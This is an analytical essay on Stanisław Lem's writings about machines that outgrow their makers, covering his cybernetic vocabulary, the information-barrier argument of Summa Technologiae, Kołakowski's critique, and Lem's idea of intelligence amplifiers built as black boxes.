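# Stanisław Lem on machines that outgrow their makers, 1964 to 1981

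## Lem, cybernetics and the two books

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish novelist and essayist. English-speaking readers know him mainly for *Solaris* (1961), a novel about scientists who cannot make sense of an ocean that seems to think. He also wrote long works of nonfiction about science and technology. Two of his books deal at length with machines more intelligent than their builders. *Summa Technologiae*, published in Polish in 1964, is a treatise, and *Golem XIV*, published in part in 1973 and complete in 1981, is fiction in the form of a computer's lectures. Such a machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far above the human level. The related term technological singularity comes from the American novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who used it for the point past which smarter-than-human minds make the future unpredictable.

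Lem, the son of a well-off doctor, grew up in Lwów, then a Polish city and now Lviv in Ukraine. He wanted to study at the polytechnic, but after the Soviet invasion of 1939 the new authorities barred him for his "bourgeois origin", and his father's connections got him into medicine instead. The family was Jewish and survived the German occupation on false papers, while Lem worked as a car mechanic and welder. In 1945 the Soviet Union annexed the city and the Lems moved to Kraków. There he completed the medical course at the Jagiellonian University but skipped the final examinations because he expected that a degree would make him an army doctor, perhaps for life. When he took up the subject of thinking machines, he had medical training but no post in engineering or mathematics.

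Lem came to cybernetics through a science seminar that Mieczysław Choynowski ran for the university's research assistants in the late 1940s. Choynowski wrote to institutions in Canada and the United States asking for books that Polish scholars could not get. Lem could not read English, so he learned it from these books. Paweł Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, quotes Lem's recollection that he started with Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* and a dictionary, and worked through the book much as Champollion had worked through the hieroglyphs.

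### A suspect science

Wiener, an American mathematician, published that book in 1948 and gave the field its name. Cybernetics is the science of control, feedback and information in machines, organisms and societies. It grew partly out of wartime work on calculating trajectories for anti-aircraft fire, and partly out of seminars at Harvard where engineers, mathematicians, biologists and doctors noticed that the same formulae fitted certain processes in calculating machines and nervous systems. Henryk Greniewski, a Polish logician who did much to popularise the field, compared it to geometry, which applies equally to cutting wood and cutting stone. Cybernetics likewise studies what a nerve and a telegraph line have in common. This link between biology and machines probably appealed to the young Lem, who had medical training.

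Enthusiasm for cybernetics was awkward in Poland. A philosophical dictionary of 1955 described it as a "reactionary pseudoscience" aimed against dialectical materialism. Lem later recalled sitting in a café in the early 1950s before a learned panel that was deciding whether to allow the publication of his novel *The Magellan Nebula*. The panel accused him of smuggling cybernetics into this harmless book for teenagers, where he had tried to hide it under the invented name "mechaneuristics".

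The official line on cybernetics reversed after 1956, and within a few years Soviet planners had made it one of the leading disciplines in the USSR. Russian translations of Wiener and of the English cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby appeared at the end of the 1950s, and Polish translations followed in 1960 and 1961. A Polish Society of Cybernetics was founded in 1962, with the economist Oskar Lange as its first chairman.

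Lem's *Dialogues* came out in 1957, too early for most Polish readers to know its terms, and it gives almost no help with them. It consists of eight conversations between Hylas, a naive enthusiast, and Philonous, the sage who corrects him, both borrowed from the philosopher George Berkeley. They discuss whether an atom-by-atom copy of a dead man would be the same man, whether a machine could be conscious, and, in the seventh dialogue, what goes wrong in a centrally planned economy. The very long title of the first edition already mentions machines for governing and deceitful electronic brains. In the third dialogue Lem discusses an idea important to the later books, a threshold of complexity beyond which a system can produce others as complex as itself, which is one step short of a machine that outgrows its makers.

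The book received little attention. Majewski counts a short notice, a summary and one hostile review, whose author found the sage's speeches boring and pointless. Lem said the reviewer might as well have complained that an omelette fell short of the standards for a beefsteak.

Lem later became less enthusiastic about the book. Penguin Random House's *Dialogues* reports that in the preface to the second edition he described it as "conceived under the spell of cybernetics" and spoke of an "almost limitless cognitive optimism". He left the text unchanged and added critical essays. Majewski thinks that in 1957 Lem adopted Wiener's optimism but ignored his warnings about what people would do with the new science, and that Lem afterwards became more pessimistic than Wiener. The two books about machines that outgrow their makers belong to this later period, when cybernetics had become respectable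 and Lem was starting to doubt it.

He had some reason to. Majewski describes how Polish followers extended the vocabulary to psychology and history until it explained very little. Józef Kossecki, a social cyberneticist of the 1970s, wrote that the Polish nobility had once been the nation's "homeostat" and that the partitions of Poland came when no other class was strong enough to take over that role. Lem kept his distance from this school, and Majewski finds no references to Polish cyberneticists in Lem's work. But Lem also applied the same words to societies, so they need exact definitions.

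### Feedback, homeostat, black box

Feedback is the return of information about a result to whatever produces that result. A steam engine, for example, drives a regulator that automatically cuts the steam when the engine runs too fast and lets in more when it slows. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction works against the change. Positive feedback pushes a change further in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the hum grows to a shriek. Lem thought of the Cold War as a system with strong positive feedback and only a small negative component, swinging between crisis and détente.

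A homeostat is a system that keeps its vital variables within limits by reacting to changes around it. The human body keeps its internal temperature near 37 degrees by shivering and drawing blood away from the skin on a cold day and sweating on a hot one. In 1948 Ashby built a machine that imitated this self-correction and named it the Homeostat; Majewski regards it as the first practical success of cybernetics. Lem extended the idea much further. He described tools and industries as organs with which the human species holds its conditions steady, and he wondered whether people might one day regulate the climate, or even a star. This extension is legitimate as long as one can name the variable and the limits, which is easy with body temperature. Kossecki's nobility does not meet this condition, and Lem's own social examples do not always meet it.

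A black box is a device known only by what goes in and what comes out. Most people treat a lift that way. They press a button and the lift goes to that floor, and only the engineer who has the drawings understands how it works. Lem pointed out that no single person understands all the devices of a modern society, although its members between them do. He then asked what would happen if cybernetics produced devices that nobody understood, not even their designers. In what follows, "black box" means a device of this last kind.

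All of these terms can apply to one machine. A regulator for an economy would work by feedback if it took in reports of its own effects, act as a homeostat if it held output and employment within set limits, and be a black box if no economist or engineer could explain how it did so. Lem took the possibility of such a machine seriously in 1964.

### A treatise and an edition of lectures that never took place

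Lem jokingly named *Summa Technologiae* after Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, and the book is nearly as broad as its title implies. The chapters range from civilisations elsewhere in the universe to artificial worlds and the redesign of the human body. The fourth covers thinking machines and is titled "Intellectronics", Lem's word for the technology of artificial intelligence. Joanna Zylinska, whose English translation appeared in 2013, calls the book a treatise on futurology, technology and science, though one with many puns.

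Plain assertions in *Summa*, a treatise, are Lem's own views. In an interview with the critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay Jr., Lem said that in his discursive books he was "merely expressing" his convictions (Csicsery-Ronay and Lem, 1986). Csicsery-Ronay asked the questions in English, and Lem answered in writing, in Polish.

Bogna Konior notes in *Existential Technologies*, an essay on *Summa*, that the book's purpose is to discuss what the future might be rather than what it should be. When Lem describes a machine, he is neither recommending that anyone build it nor predicting when it will exist. He begins the book by mocking forecasters, among them the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who held in 1948 that nuclear weapons would stay within the kiloton range, and the nineteenth-century draftsmen who filled the skies of the future with balloons. He also distrusted forecasts that were shaped like stories.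 He suggested that a thinker of the 1930s, told that two hostile blocs would each be able to destroy the other by 1960, would predict either annihilation or disarmament. Neither happened, and the world carried on, "moaning", like a patient who neither dies nor recovers. This is a reason to be cautious about reading a final catastrophe or a final rescue into what Lem wrote about machines.

Lem altered the text of *Summa* for the editions of 1967 and 1974, and Zylinska translated the 1974 version. A sentence in the English *Summa* may therefore have been written after 1964, which matters wherever a year or two decides who had an idea first. The wording sometimes helps to date a passage. In the chapter on thinking machines, Lem says that cybernetics is "only twenty years old", which fits the 1960s much better than 1974.

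Lem wrote *Golem XIV* as a mock scholarly edition of lectures by a computer that the American military built but could not make serve its intended purpose. The first part appeared in 1973 in *Wielkość urojona* (*Imaginary Magnitude*), a collection of introductions to books that do not exist. According to Stanisław Bereś (2015), in *Potwór z Massachusetts*, the 1973 version contained a foreword by the fictional Dr Irving T. Creve, a publisher's introduction attributed to MIT Press, instructions for people attending sessions with the machine, and Golem's first lecture. The complete book, published in Kraków as *Golem XIV* (1981), adds a farewell lecture, numbered 43, and an afterword, but Bereś reports that it omits the publisher's introduction. The first lecture is about the origins of the cosmos and of humankind, and the farewell lecture is about the place of reason in the galaxy.

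Lem invented both Golem and the scholars who present its words, and he gave the scholars opinions of their own. Many readers have set this framing aside and treated Golem as Lem with more memory. In the English abstract of his article *The Massachusetts Monster*, Bereś calls Golem Lem's "digital porte parole", or spokesman.

Lem's testimony partly supports that. In an undated note on his official website, Lem.pl, he wrote that Golem's views are "generally mine", and he compared the book to a magnifying projector whose pictures, once reduced, turn out to be what he thought. He accepted as his own Golem's teaching on the accidental origin of humankind and the thesis that individual organisms merely serve the genetic code. He said that Golem overstates the thesis, and that he had published it three years before Richard Dawkins wrote about selfish genes. Golem also finds human emotion and the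 morality of the Gospels redundant, and wants human beings to abandon their humanity for greater intelligence. Lem said he held neither opinion and did not think anyone could seriously advocate the second.

He was more guarded in the interview with Csicsery-Ronay. He put "some faith" in Golem's ideas, since one could extrapolate them from real successes in computing and automata theory, but he wanted readers to take the vision with a grain of salt. Golem says it is only supposing, he added, and "I merely supposed about his suppositions." The two statements differ slightly, but they fit together fairly well if one separates the subjects. Lem largely agreed with his machine on evolution and human nature, but he knew he was guessing about the higher levels of mind, where nobody has any evidence.

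His other fiction calls for the same caution. Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that he put the scientific ideas he thought unrealisable into his satirical and grotesque writing and kept them out of serious novels such as *Solaris*. The critic N. Katherine Hayles found that ideas Lem scorns in *Summa* as idle speculation reappear as the plots of comic stories in *The Cyberiad* (1965). *Golem XIV* is by turns solemn and tongue-in-cheek, so it fits neither category. It is safest to credit Lem with what he asserts in *Summa*, and with Golem's opinions only where he claimed them elsewhere.

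In his note on Lem.pl, Lem says that while writing Golem's lectures he concluded that a brain can be separated from a personality. For that reason, his Golem regards taking on a character as a constraint on its mind. If Lem was right, a very great intelligence could exist without the ambitions or attachments people expect it to have, and nobody could predict its conduct from that of clever people.

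## Why Lem thought technology runs ahead of human control

Lem's reason for expecting thinking machines comes from the opening chapters of *Summa Technologiae*, which discuss technology in general. He thought that a civilisation like the present one would come to need such machines, whether or not anybody wanted them, because its science would run short of scientists. This forecast rests on his view that people make technology without controlling its course, or control it only for short periods.

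### Goals that nobody chose

Lem defined technologies as ways of reaching goals that a society has set itself, within the limits of its knowledge and its ability to organise, and also goals that "no one has identified at the outset". People cannot ask for light and get only light, as God does in Genesis. In practice, the original goal splits in two or another replaces it. Alchemists looking for the philosopher's stone invented porcelain, and none of the physicists who discovered atomic energy meant to make it possible to end life on Earth. Lem granted that intention plays a larger part as knowledge grows, making surprises rarer, but he thought the remaining ones could be almost apocalyptic in scale.

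Lem saw one constant tendency beneath technology's changing goals, which was to continue the work of shells, fangs and warm blood. Technology makes the human species a homeostat that alters its surroundings, whereas most animals adapt to theirs. But the power to keep things steady is also a power to upset them. Lem remarks that anyone who could switch stars on and off could also wipe out inhabited planets. He did not trust humanism as a safeguard and wrote that "the only way to deal with technology is with another technology." Atomic energy, for instance, was expected to free people from limited stocks of coal and oil, but it left them with radioactive waste that nobody knew how to handle.

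Lem thought the customs and norms that might be expected to keep technology in check were weakening. Older people pass these on to the young, but have little to teach once their children's lives no longer repeat their own.

### "Who causes whom?"

Lem asks whether technology causes us or we cause it, and whether that relation changes over history. His first example is farming, which developed over many generations rather than being invented by one Stone Age genius who convinced the others. Each generation found its own technology as natural as sunrise. He believed that great technologies still arise partly this way, because their effects on habits and morals outlast the people who introduce them.

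Lem starts from the usual view that technology supplies the means and people deserve the credit or blame for using them. He then drops it because "technology constructs us and our views, including our views on morality." If doctors could resurrect the dead, he says, killing would still be wrong, but it would be no more of a crime than slapping someone in anger. The standards by which people judge a technology therefore depend in part on the technologies they already have.

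People are not helpless, even though technology runs ahead of their control. An individual can choose a career and change it, and Lem asks whether a civilisation could ever choose its path in the same way. It would first have to make food, clothing, transport and health care as plentiful and unnoticed as air. Even then it would choose from a limited list of options, and it would face the same situation again at each higher level. The answer therefore depends on the stage a society has reached and on who is asking. Majewski quotes the critic Małgorzata Szpakowska, who observed that for a single person technical development is as external and unavoidable as biological evolution is for a single animal.

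### Two evolutions

Lem called this unplanned development technoevolution, and he meant the comparison with biology seriously. He wrote in his essay "Thirty Years Later" (1991) that the book grew from a conviction that living processes would be an "inspirational gold mine" for engineers.

Lem describes a new species as starting out small, clumsy and similar to its ancestors. It survives on the margins until conditions change, then spreads and branches into specialised forms. Before it dies out it often grows to a giant size, and a few descendants live on where competition is weak. He thought machines followed the same course. The first car looked like a coach with its shaft cut off and moved more slowly than a horse. Later cars drove out the stagecoach and branched into buses, fire engines and tanks. He compared the last, giant zeppelins of the 1930s to brontosaurs. He also likened a car's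 chrome plating to a peacock's plumage, since the plating does little to help the car run and the plumage does little to help the bird survive. In this comparison, fashion plays the role of sexual selection.

Examples like these prove little by themselves, because Lem could pick ones that suited his argument. He also wrongly expected air-cushion vehicles to replace the car, leaving the motor lawnmower as perhaps its last descendant.

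Lem's better argument concerns what kind of system technology is. The French writer Pierre de Latil had ranked devices by their freedom of action. A hammer has almost none. A steam engine with a regulator corrects itself, an animal can also change its own program, and an evolving species can rebuild its body. A system with still more freedom could choose the material it consists of. Lem pointed out that technology as a whole has all these freedoms, since it can change completely and draw on any material in the universe. Its program also comes from inside, because designers and buyers respond to each other, and one can seldom say which of them determined a product's design.

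Lem discusses at length several differences between biological and technical evolution. Nature causes the first, while people, at least for now, cause the second. A species cannot stop for a redesign, because every change has to be useful at once, whereas engineers can abandon one technology and start again with another. But the living cell is far more versatile than any tool. Trilobites, chamomile and crocodiles all consist of cells with the same basic structure, while a pair of pliers copies a single movement of the hand.

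The difference between evolution and engineering that matters most for control is knowledge. Evolution works by trial and error, and for a long time engineers did too. They built steam engines before they had thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before they had a theory of flight. But Lem noted that while Edison could arrive at a dynamo by trial and error, nobody could arrive at a nuclear reactor that way. Modern engineers therefore need theory, which gives them foresight that evolution never had.

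Lem noted a difference in an endnote, however. Established species cannot interbreed, but any two fields of knowledge can combine, as cybernetics and medicine did. The number of new technologies at a given time therefore depends on all the existing ones, so development keeps accelerating and takes turns that nobody foresees, such as cybernetics itself. If Lem is right, engineers can be much better than their grandfathers at predicting how a particular machine will behave, but no better at predicting where technology as a whole is going.

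Governments can speed up or slow down technological development, within limits. Lem's example was the American plan to spend twenty billion dollars on reaching the Moon around 1969. Two hundred billion, he wrote, would not have put anyone there within six months.

Nobody decided to start the process either. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had compared the rise of industrial civilisation to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each discovery leads to others and growth sustains itself above a critical rate. On this account, a society reaches that rate only by rare luck. India had a rustproof iron pillar and China had gunpowder, but the discoveries needed to continue the chain were missing. Lem thought that this explanation left out social structure. Enough inquisitive people have to live in a society that lets them act, and small differences between European and Japanese feudalism may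 explain why Europeans started the process first. He admitted that his sketch was full of simplifications.

### The information barrier

Like a chain reaction that runs out of fuel, the growth of science ends when there are no more people to sustain it. Lem took his growth figures from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, author of *Science Since Babylon* (1961). Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013) reports Price's finding that the number of new journals doubled every fifteen years. In 1944, the librarian Fremont Rider had calculated that American research libraries were doubling every sixteen years, and that by 2040 Yale would own about 200 million volumes on 6,000 miles of shelves. Price (1965) stressed how regular the growth of science had been for nearly 300 years. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, adds that Price knew this growth could not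 last.

Lem puts the number of journals at about 100,000 and says that at the current pace there will be a million in the year 2000. At his own rate of one doubling every 15 years, the total would grow from 100,000 in 1964 to only about 530,000 in 2000. A tenfold increase takes about fifty years, so the total would not reach a million until about 2014. His forecast would be right if the count of 100,000 belonged to 1950.

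The starting figure was also too high. According to Lehigh University's *Number of Journals*, Price's graph shows all the journals founded up to a given date, including those that had since closed. Infostory's *This Day In Information* (2011) gives an estimate for 2006 of a little over 23,000 journals, with about 1.35 million articles. Lem's rate would have produced about 700,000 journals by then. Definitions of a scientific journal vary, but no reasonable one would explain a gap of that size.

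Lem's dates for when the supply of people would run out are also doubtful. He writes that at the current pace everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years, and elsewhere that the number of scientists doubles every ten years. Fifty years is five doublings, a factor of 32, so roughly one person in 32, or some 100 million people, would already have had to be a scientist. There were far fewer. Starting from three million scientists, the limit would be about ten doublings, or a century, away. That is closer to another calculation he mentions, in which American universities train only physicists and the world runs out of people at the end of the twenty-first century.

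The argument holds despite these errors because it assumes very little. If the number of scientists kept doubling, it would eventually equal the whole population, so growth must slow well before then. Lem expected this to happen thirty to seventy years after he wrote. He called it the information barrier, the point at which science can no longer absorb new information because it has run out of scientists.

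Lem thought of science as a channel that carries information about the world to a civilisation. The channel has a limited capacity, which can be increased by recruiting more scientists. But the new scientists raise new questions, which require still more scientists, and the questions keep multiplying after there is no one left to recruit.

Each additional scientist also contributes less. Lem says that discoveries double every thirty years while scientists double every ten. Over thirty years, then, the number of scientists grows eightfold and the number of discoveries twofold, and the average scientist makes a quarter as many. Discoveries per scientist halve every fifteen years:

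2^(t/30) ÷ 2^(t/10) = 2^(−t/15), where t is the time in years.

Lem does not carry his calculation further, but doing so shows how abrupt the change would be. On his figures, discoveries grow as the cube root of the number of scientists. If this still held at the barrier, and the number of scientists could then grow only as fast as a population that doubles every 35 years, discoveries would double about every 105 years instead of every 30.

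Lem considers the objection that science has always neglected some things and that good planning could keep the important fields staffed. He answers that nobody knows beforehand which fields are important. He compares research to a lottery with a million tickets, a thousand of which win. A group that buys them all gets every prize, while a group that buys half may get none. Taken literally, this is a poor comparison, since the chance that a random half contains no winner is smaller than one in 2 to the power of 1,000. It works only if the winning tickets are grouped together, so that giving up one field means losing many at once. His example of penicillin is more convincing, because the study of fungi seemed to be one of the most useless branches of botany until it began to save lives.

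Lem also thought that some discoveries have to come in time. If coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, physicists would hardly have developed atomic energy in the middle of the twentieth, because the work needed enormous amounts of power. He guessed that industry could run for about another hundred years on theoretical knowledge it had not yet used, and that a crisis would follow.

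One weakness of Lem's argument is that it neglects how science is funded. Majewski remarks that Lem was convinced that science and technology are independent of anything outside them. Lem accordingly treats scientists almost as a bacterial colony that grows until it fills the dish. But governments and firms decide how many scientists to pay, so the growth could end for lack of money long before it ended for lack of people. That would bring the barrier closer and make it partly a matter of policy, which weakens Lem's claim that a civilisation acts as it must and not as it wishes.

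### The Big Game

Lem describes what might happen next as a game between Civilisation and Nature that can end in victory, a draw or defeat, though he says other outcomes are possible. The game is a figure of speech, since Nature is not trying to win.

For Lem, victory over the information crisis would mean that science could take in any amount of information. An army of artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number has limits too. Science itself would have to change. One way would be to build intelligence amplifiers, machines that multiply mental power as an engine multiplies muscle power. The other, which Lem admitted sounded like make-believe, would be to "farm" information, letting knowledge grow without any brain, as it does in heredity.

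A draw would mean that the civilisation sealed itself off. If it had secure energy for millions of years, it could stop pressing further into nature and build an artificial reality, "a world within a world", with no direct connection to the one outside. It would keep developing inside, but an observer in space would notice nothing. In an endnote Lem uses this idea to explain why astronomers have found no trace of other civilisations, and he calls it the most probable hypothesis he considered. He had no evidence for it beyond this absence of traces, and he claimed only that no law of nature forbids it, as one forbids perpetual motion.

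Of the possible outcomes, Lem describes defeat most concretely. A civilisation that runs short of researchers gives up one field after another and develops unevenly. It might learn to survive disturbances in its star and then die in an epidemic, or stop studying its history and forget its past. The fields depend on one another, so neglecting physics harms medicine. The results of a bad choice may take centuries to appear, and by then it is too late to reverse it. Such a society might have to restrict births and the choice of profession. Lem imagined rises and falls over hundreds of years rather than a sudden collapse.

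Lem compared science to a tree whose twigs multiply faster than the people available to tend them. Infostory quotes a count that gives this some support. The National Register of Scientific and Technical Personnel, an American roster, listed about 54 specialisations when it began shortly after the Second World War and more than 900 twenty years later, though part of the increase must come from how officials divided up the subjects. Lem thought his own civilisation was already too specialised in weapons, which reminded him of the huge jaws and armour of Mesozoic reptiles. He blamed politics for this and believed a united humanity could undo it.

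Lem argues that people should develop cybernetics because without it neither a victory nor a draw is possible. He says they will build machines that help them think because their science has outgrown them, not because they want artificial company or a rival.

Continued technical progress is less strictly necessary than Lem makes it sound. He says that slower progress would bring decline and not just stagnation, but he assumes that the population keeps growing at the rate of the 1960s. A society with a stable population might live with fewer discoveries for a long time. Lem himself wanted birth control, so he could hardly have called a stable population impossible.

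### Kołakowski's objection

The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski reviewed *Summa* in the literary monthly *Twórczość* in November 1964. He admired the book, but it exasperated him. According to *Kołakowski i Lem* (Kolwas, 2010), a master's thesis on the quarrel, he objected that Lem had mixed solid information with fantasy so thoroughly that readers could not tell them apart. Kołakowski wrote that real technological dreams in Poland concerned telephones that would connect Warsaw with the suburb of Pruszków, and razor blades that would shave.

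Kołakowski also thought that Lem was too enthusiastic about cybernetics. Lem had claimed that it could describe human behaviour more precisely than novelists do, and that literature was in crisis as a result. Kołakowski replied that, if so, the crisis should have begun with the medical descriptions of Hippocrates. Lem later removed a chapter on art and technology from the book and regretted it.

Kołakowski's most serious charge was that Lem was a "brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy", which, according to the explanation Majewski quotes, means someone who believes that no real human problem lies beyond technical means. Kołakowski conceded that the book was full of dangers and conflicts, so he was not accusing Lem of naive optimism. He argued that science explains things while philosophy tries to understand them in the light of values, and that science cannot take over philosophy's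 work.

The objection is that even if the remedy for one technology is always another, somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and which harms are worth accepting for which benefits, and no experiment can settle that. According to Kolwas, Kołakowski found such values in Lem's own writing, for example in the misgivings that keep people from handing all power to a machine. Lem regarded untestable beliefs as socially harmful, but these values are untestable too, and without them people would have no basis for deciding what the machines were for. Kołakowski therefore called him a philosopher in spite of himself. Lem's remark that technology shapes morality makes the problem worse, because people would then be judging each new technology by standards they owed to earlier ones.

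Lem first replied in a 1965 discussion of the book in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne*. Majewski quotes him as saying that he was an ideologist of technocracy only as much as a man in a dinghy in mid-ocean is a believer in oars, sail and mast. He recommended technology because he saw no other way to survive its effects, not out of enthusiasm.

By 1991 Kołakowski had reprinted the review without changes, and Lem answered again in "Thirty Years Later". He chose the part of *Summa* that had seemed most like fiction, "phantomatics", the technology of artificial experiences that a person cannot tell from real ones. Virtual reality had since appeared, and he said it fulfilled his forecast. He also argued that technology had now invaded philosophy by making an old question about knowledge practical. A firm called W-Industries forbade its employees to drive for half an hour after a simulated drive,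 because they might confuse the two. If people can mistake a simulated world for the real one, nobody can be quite certain which one he is in.

Kołakowski replied mockingly that he had never denied that illusions could improve, and that perfect ones still did not exist. Lem partly conceded in 1996, when he admitted to "triumphalism". He wrote that virtual reality was to his phantomatics roughly what a steam-driven three-wheeler of 1769 is to a new Mercedes.

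Lem had the better argument against the charge that he wrote fairy tales, at least for phantomatics. He had extended real engineering in a direction that engineers later took, although some of his other extensions, such as his forecast of a million journals, went wrong. His point about knowledge is weaker. Kolwas thinks Kołakowski should have accepted it, since Kołakowski himself had written that the mere possibility of a deceiving demon puts knowledge in doubt. But if the possibility is enough, philosophers had the problem long before anyone built a simulator.

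The charge about values remains largely unanswered, because having good reason to use technology does not settle what to use it for. Lem had already raised this question himself in the second chapter of *Summa*, where he imagines a society that has freed itself from want and must ask "What now?" He rejects a life of pure consumption because he thinks it would lead to stagnation, but says only that such a civilisation decides for itself what it should value.

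## Growing a mind that nobody understands

Lem saw two ways past the information barrier, building intelligence amplifiers and farming information. Both require engineers to make something they cannot fully understand. *Summa* explains intelligence amplifiers in its fourth chapter and information farming in its seventh.

### Ashby's amplifier

Lem took the idea of an intelligence amplifier from Ashby, who proposed it in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). People had used machines far stronger than their muscles for more than a century, and Ashby asked whether they could also build machines that outdid their brains. A crane's engine supplies almost all the force that lifts the load, and the driver only steers. Ashby wanted to divide mental work in the same way, so that a person would specify what counts as a solution and the machine would find one.

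This assumes Ashby's view that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. Producing the possible answers is easy, since any random process will do. In Lem's retelling, a butterfly fluttering over a flower may by chance tap out the binomial theorem in Morse code, and the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell it out several hundred thousand times a second. Lem remarks that the air in his room must therefore contain much better statements on his subject than his own. They are useless because nobody can find them among the nonsense. An intelligence amplifier would be a machine that finds them.

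Producing messages at random is practical only when they are short. A given string of n binary symbols appears on average once in 2^n random strings. For twelve symbols, roughly the length Lem gives for the theorem, that is once in 4,096. For a hundred symbols, enough for about twenty letters of ordinary text, it is once in about 10^30. A machine that tried every string would never finish a sentence. It would have to narrow the choice in steps, with some sign at each one that it was getting closer.

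Lem himself objected that Ashby's machine could choose between paths but could not guess, as an original scientist does, that a path existed. Ashby could reply that the random possibilities already include the new path, but the selector still needs a test for recognising it, and a new idea in science often changes what people think they are looking for. Lem seems right about science, but his objection matters less for an economy or a factory, where people can say in advance which quantities should stay within which limits. Lem thought Ashby's amplifier would most likely be a machine for this kind of task.

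### An IQ of 10,000

Lem wrote that average people score between 100 and 110 on the usual intelligence tests and that the rare top scores are around 180 or 190. A worker operating an industrial machine commands about a hundred times his own strength. An amplifier that multiplied intelligence by the same factor would have an IQ of 100 × 100 = 10,000, and Lem thought it just as possible as a machine a hundred times as strong as a man.

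Multiplying an IQ by 100 has no meaning, because a modern IQ test ranks people and does not measure an amount of anything. Its designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. A score of 190 is six standard deviations above average, which about one person in a billion would reach. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average, and no population is large enough for that rank to mean anything. The result also depends on the designers' arbitrary choice of average. If they had chosen 500 and kept the same standard deviation, multiplying the average by 100 would give 50,000, which is 3,300 standard deviations above average. Strength can be multiplied because it has a true zero, so "a hundred times as strong" means the same in kilograms as in pounds.

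Nothing in Lem's argument depends on the number. He needs only the looser claim that a machine could solve problems far beyond any person.

The designer of such a machine faces an apparent paradox. If he writes a plan of action for the machine in the usual way, the plan limits how intelligent the machine can be. Lem compares the task to lifting oneself by the hair with a hundred-kilo weight tied to one's feet, but then says it only seems impossible.

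The paradox is weaker than Lem makes it sound. A programmer specifies the steps a machine takes but need not know where they lead. IBM's programmers used fairly conventional methods to build Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though none of them could have beaten him themselves. The difficulty remains for problems such as recognising a face, where nobody can write down good steps, and Lem's solution is meant for these.

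Lem says that building the amplifier is impossible only if the designer insists on a mathematical account of it first. The designer could instead treat it as a black box, accept "the gray zone of our ignorance" inside it, and judge it by its answers. The designer in this passage is still a person, whereas in the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 proposal, machines design better machines.

### Ciliates, a ditch and a centipede

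Lem admits that this may sound like the theatre of the absurd, so he gives examples. In one, which he insists somebody has tried, an experimenter pours powdered iron into a small aquarium with a colony of ciliates, which are single-celled animals. The ciliates swallow a little iron with their food, and a magnetic field outside the tank then affects how they move. The changes in the field are the input and the ciliates' movements are the output. The experimenter has built this system from parts that he could not draw a diagram of. Lem says that one could also try colloids, or an electric current in a mixture of solutions, where substances that settle out change how well the mixture conducts.

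The ciliates show only that somebody can build a system out of parts nobody understands. An amplifier must also give correct answers, and Lem does not say how to get the ciliates to do anything useful. He concedes this, and adds that such trials had led to no breakthrough and that many cyberneticists disliked the approach.

His second example is a man who wants to jump over a ditch. In Lem's caricature, a contemporary engineer will not jump until he has measured gravity and the strength of his muscles and worked out what his cerebellum does. The unorthodox cyberneticist simply jumps, and if he lands on the other side he has solved the problem. Lem thought that the jumper's brain does carry out the necessary mathematics, in nerve impulses and chemistry, but that the jumper cannot write it down because other parts of the brain do the translating into symbols. The amplifier should likewise turn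 inputs into solutions without having to put anything into words or formulae.

The jumper succeeds because he has jumped before, badly, as a child, and because his ancestors jumped too. Lem leaves this history out of the example, although it explains why the method works. A person who skips the theory needs very many attempts instead, and he has to survive the failed ones.

Lem also tells the story of a centipede that was asked how it knew which leg to lift after the eighty-ninth. It thought about this, found no answer, could no longer walk and died of hunger. People likewise use their brains without knowing how they work, and introspection has led psychologists to some very bad theories. Lem's explanation is that the ability to think evolved because it was useful, but there was no selective pressure to understand it as well.

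Lem's best evidence is the brain, a thinking system that came into existence without a designer who understood it. He makes a similar point about the body. An engineer, he says, would think it impossible to fit the complete building instructions for a device with eight trillion parts into a few thousandths of a millimetre, yet the head of a human sperm cell holds such instructions.

Lem then imagines the objection that evolution took billions of years to do this and that a technical copy might take hundreds of thousands. He answers that he does not know how to begin. Engineers will have to look everywhere, in biochemistry, living cells and solid-state physics, but they know what they are looking for and that it can exist. "We already know so much that we are halfway there!" he writes, which is either a joke or too optimistic.

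### Does a black box have an algorithm?

Lem says an engineer builds a bridge twice, first on paper and then in steel. The calculations are an algorithm, a set of instructions that specifies every step in advance. He claims that nobody can program a black box this way, since very complex systems such as a brain or a society "do not have algorithms". He grants that such systems act in a determined way and that someone could in principle represent their actions in symbols. But an algorithm has to be repeatable and allow predictions, and a society in the same situation twice may behave differently each time.

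Today's neural networks offer a test of this claim. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the results improve. Running the trained network is ordinary computing. The program multiplies the incoming numbers by the connection strengths, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer. Given the same input and random numbers, the same machine will normally produce the same output. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular explanation, points out that whoever has the computer can see every neuron and connection, and which neurons activate when the AI answers a question.

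A trained network does have an algorithm in the mathematician's sense, so Lem's claim is false as he states it. But the network has no description short enough for a person to follow and use to predict what it will do next without running it. Lem treated the algorithm and such a description as the same thing. His example of society may have misled him, because a society is never in the same situation twice, if only because its members remember the first time, whereas engineers can reset a network to exactly the state it was in before.

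Later in the same chapter Lem is more careful. Some procedures rewrite themselves as they go, and he says that whether to call them algorithms is partly an arbitrary choice, like whether to call a crystallised virus alive or dead. This weaker claim is right about trained networks, since nobody writes the solution down beforehand.

### Theories too long to read

Lem also considered whether people would at least understand what such a machine told them. One view is that no machine can think beyond human limits, perhaps because only protein can support high intelligence. He called this very improbable, since humans are probably rather ordinary among intelligent beings. Another view is that the machine would be like a teacher, and people could follow it just as children can follow Euclid's geometry, which they could never have invented.

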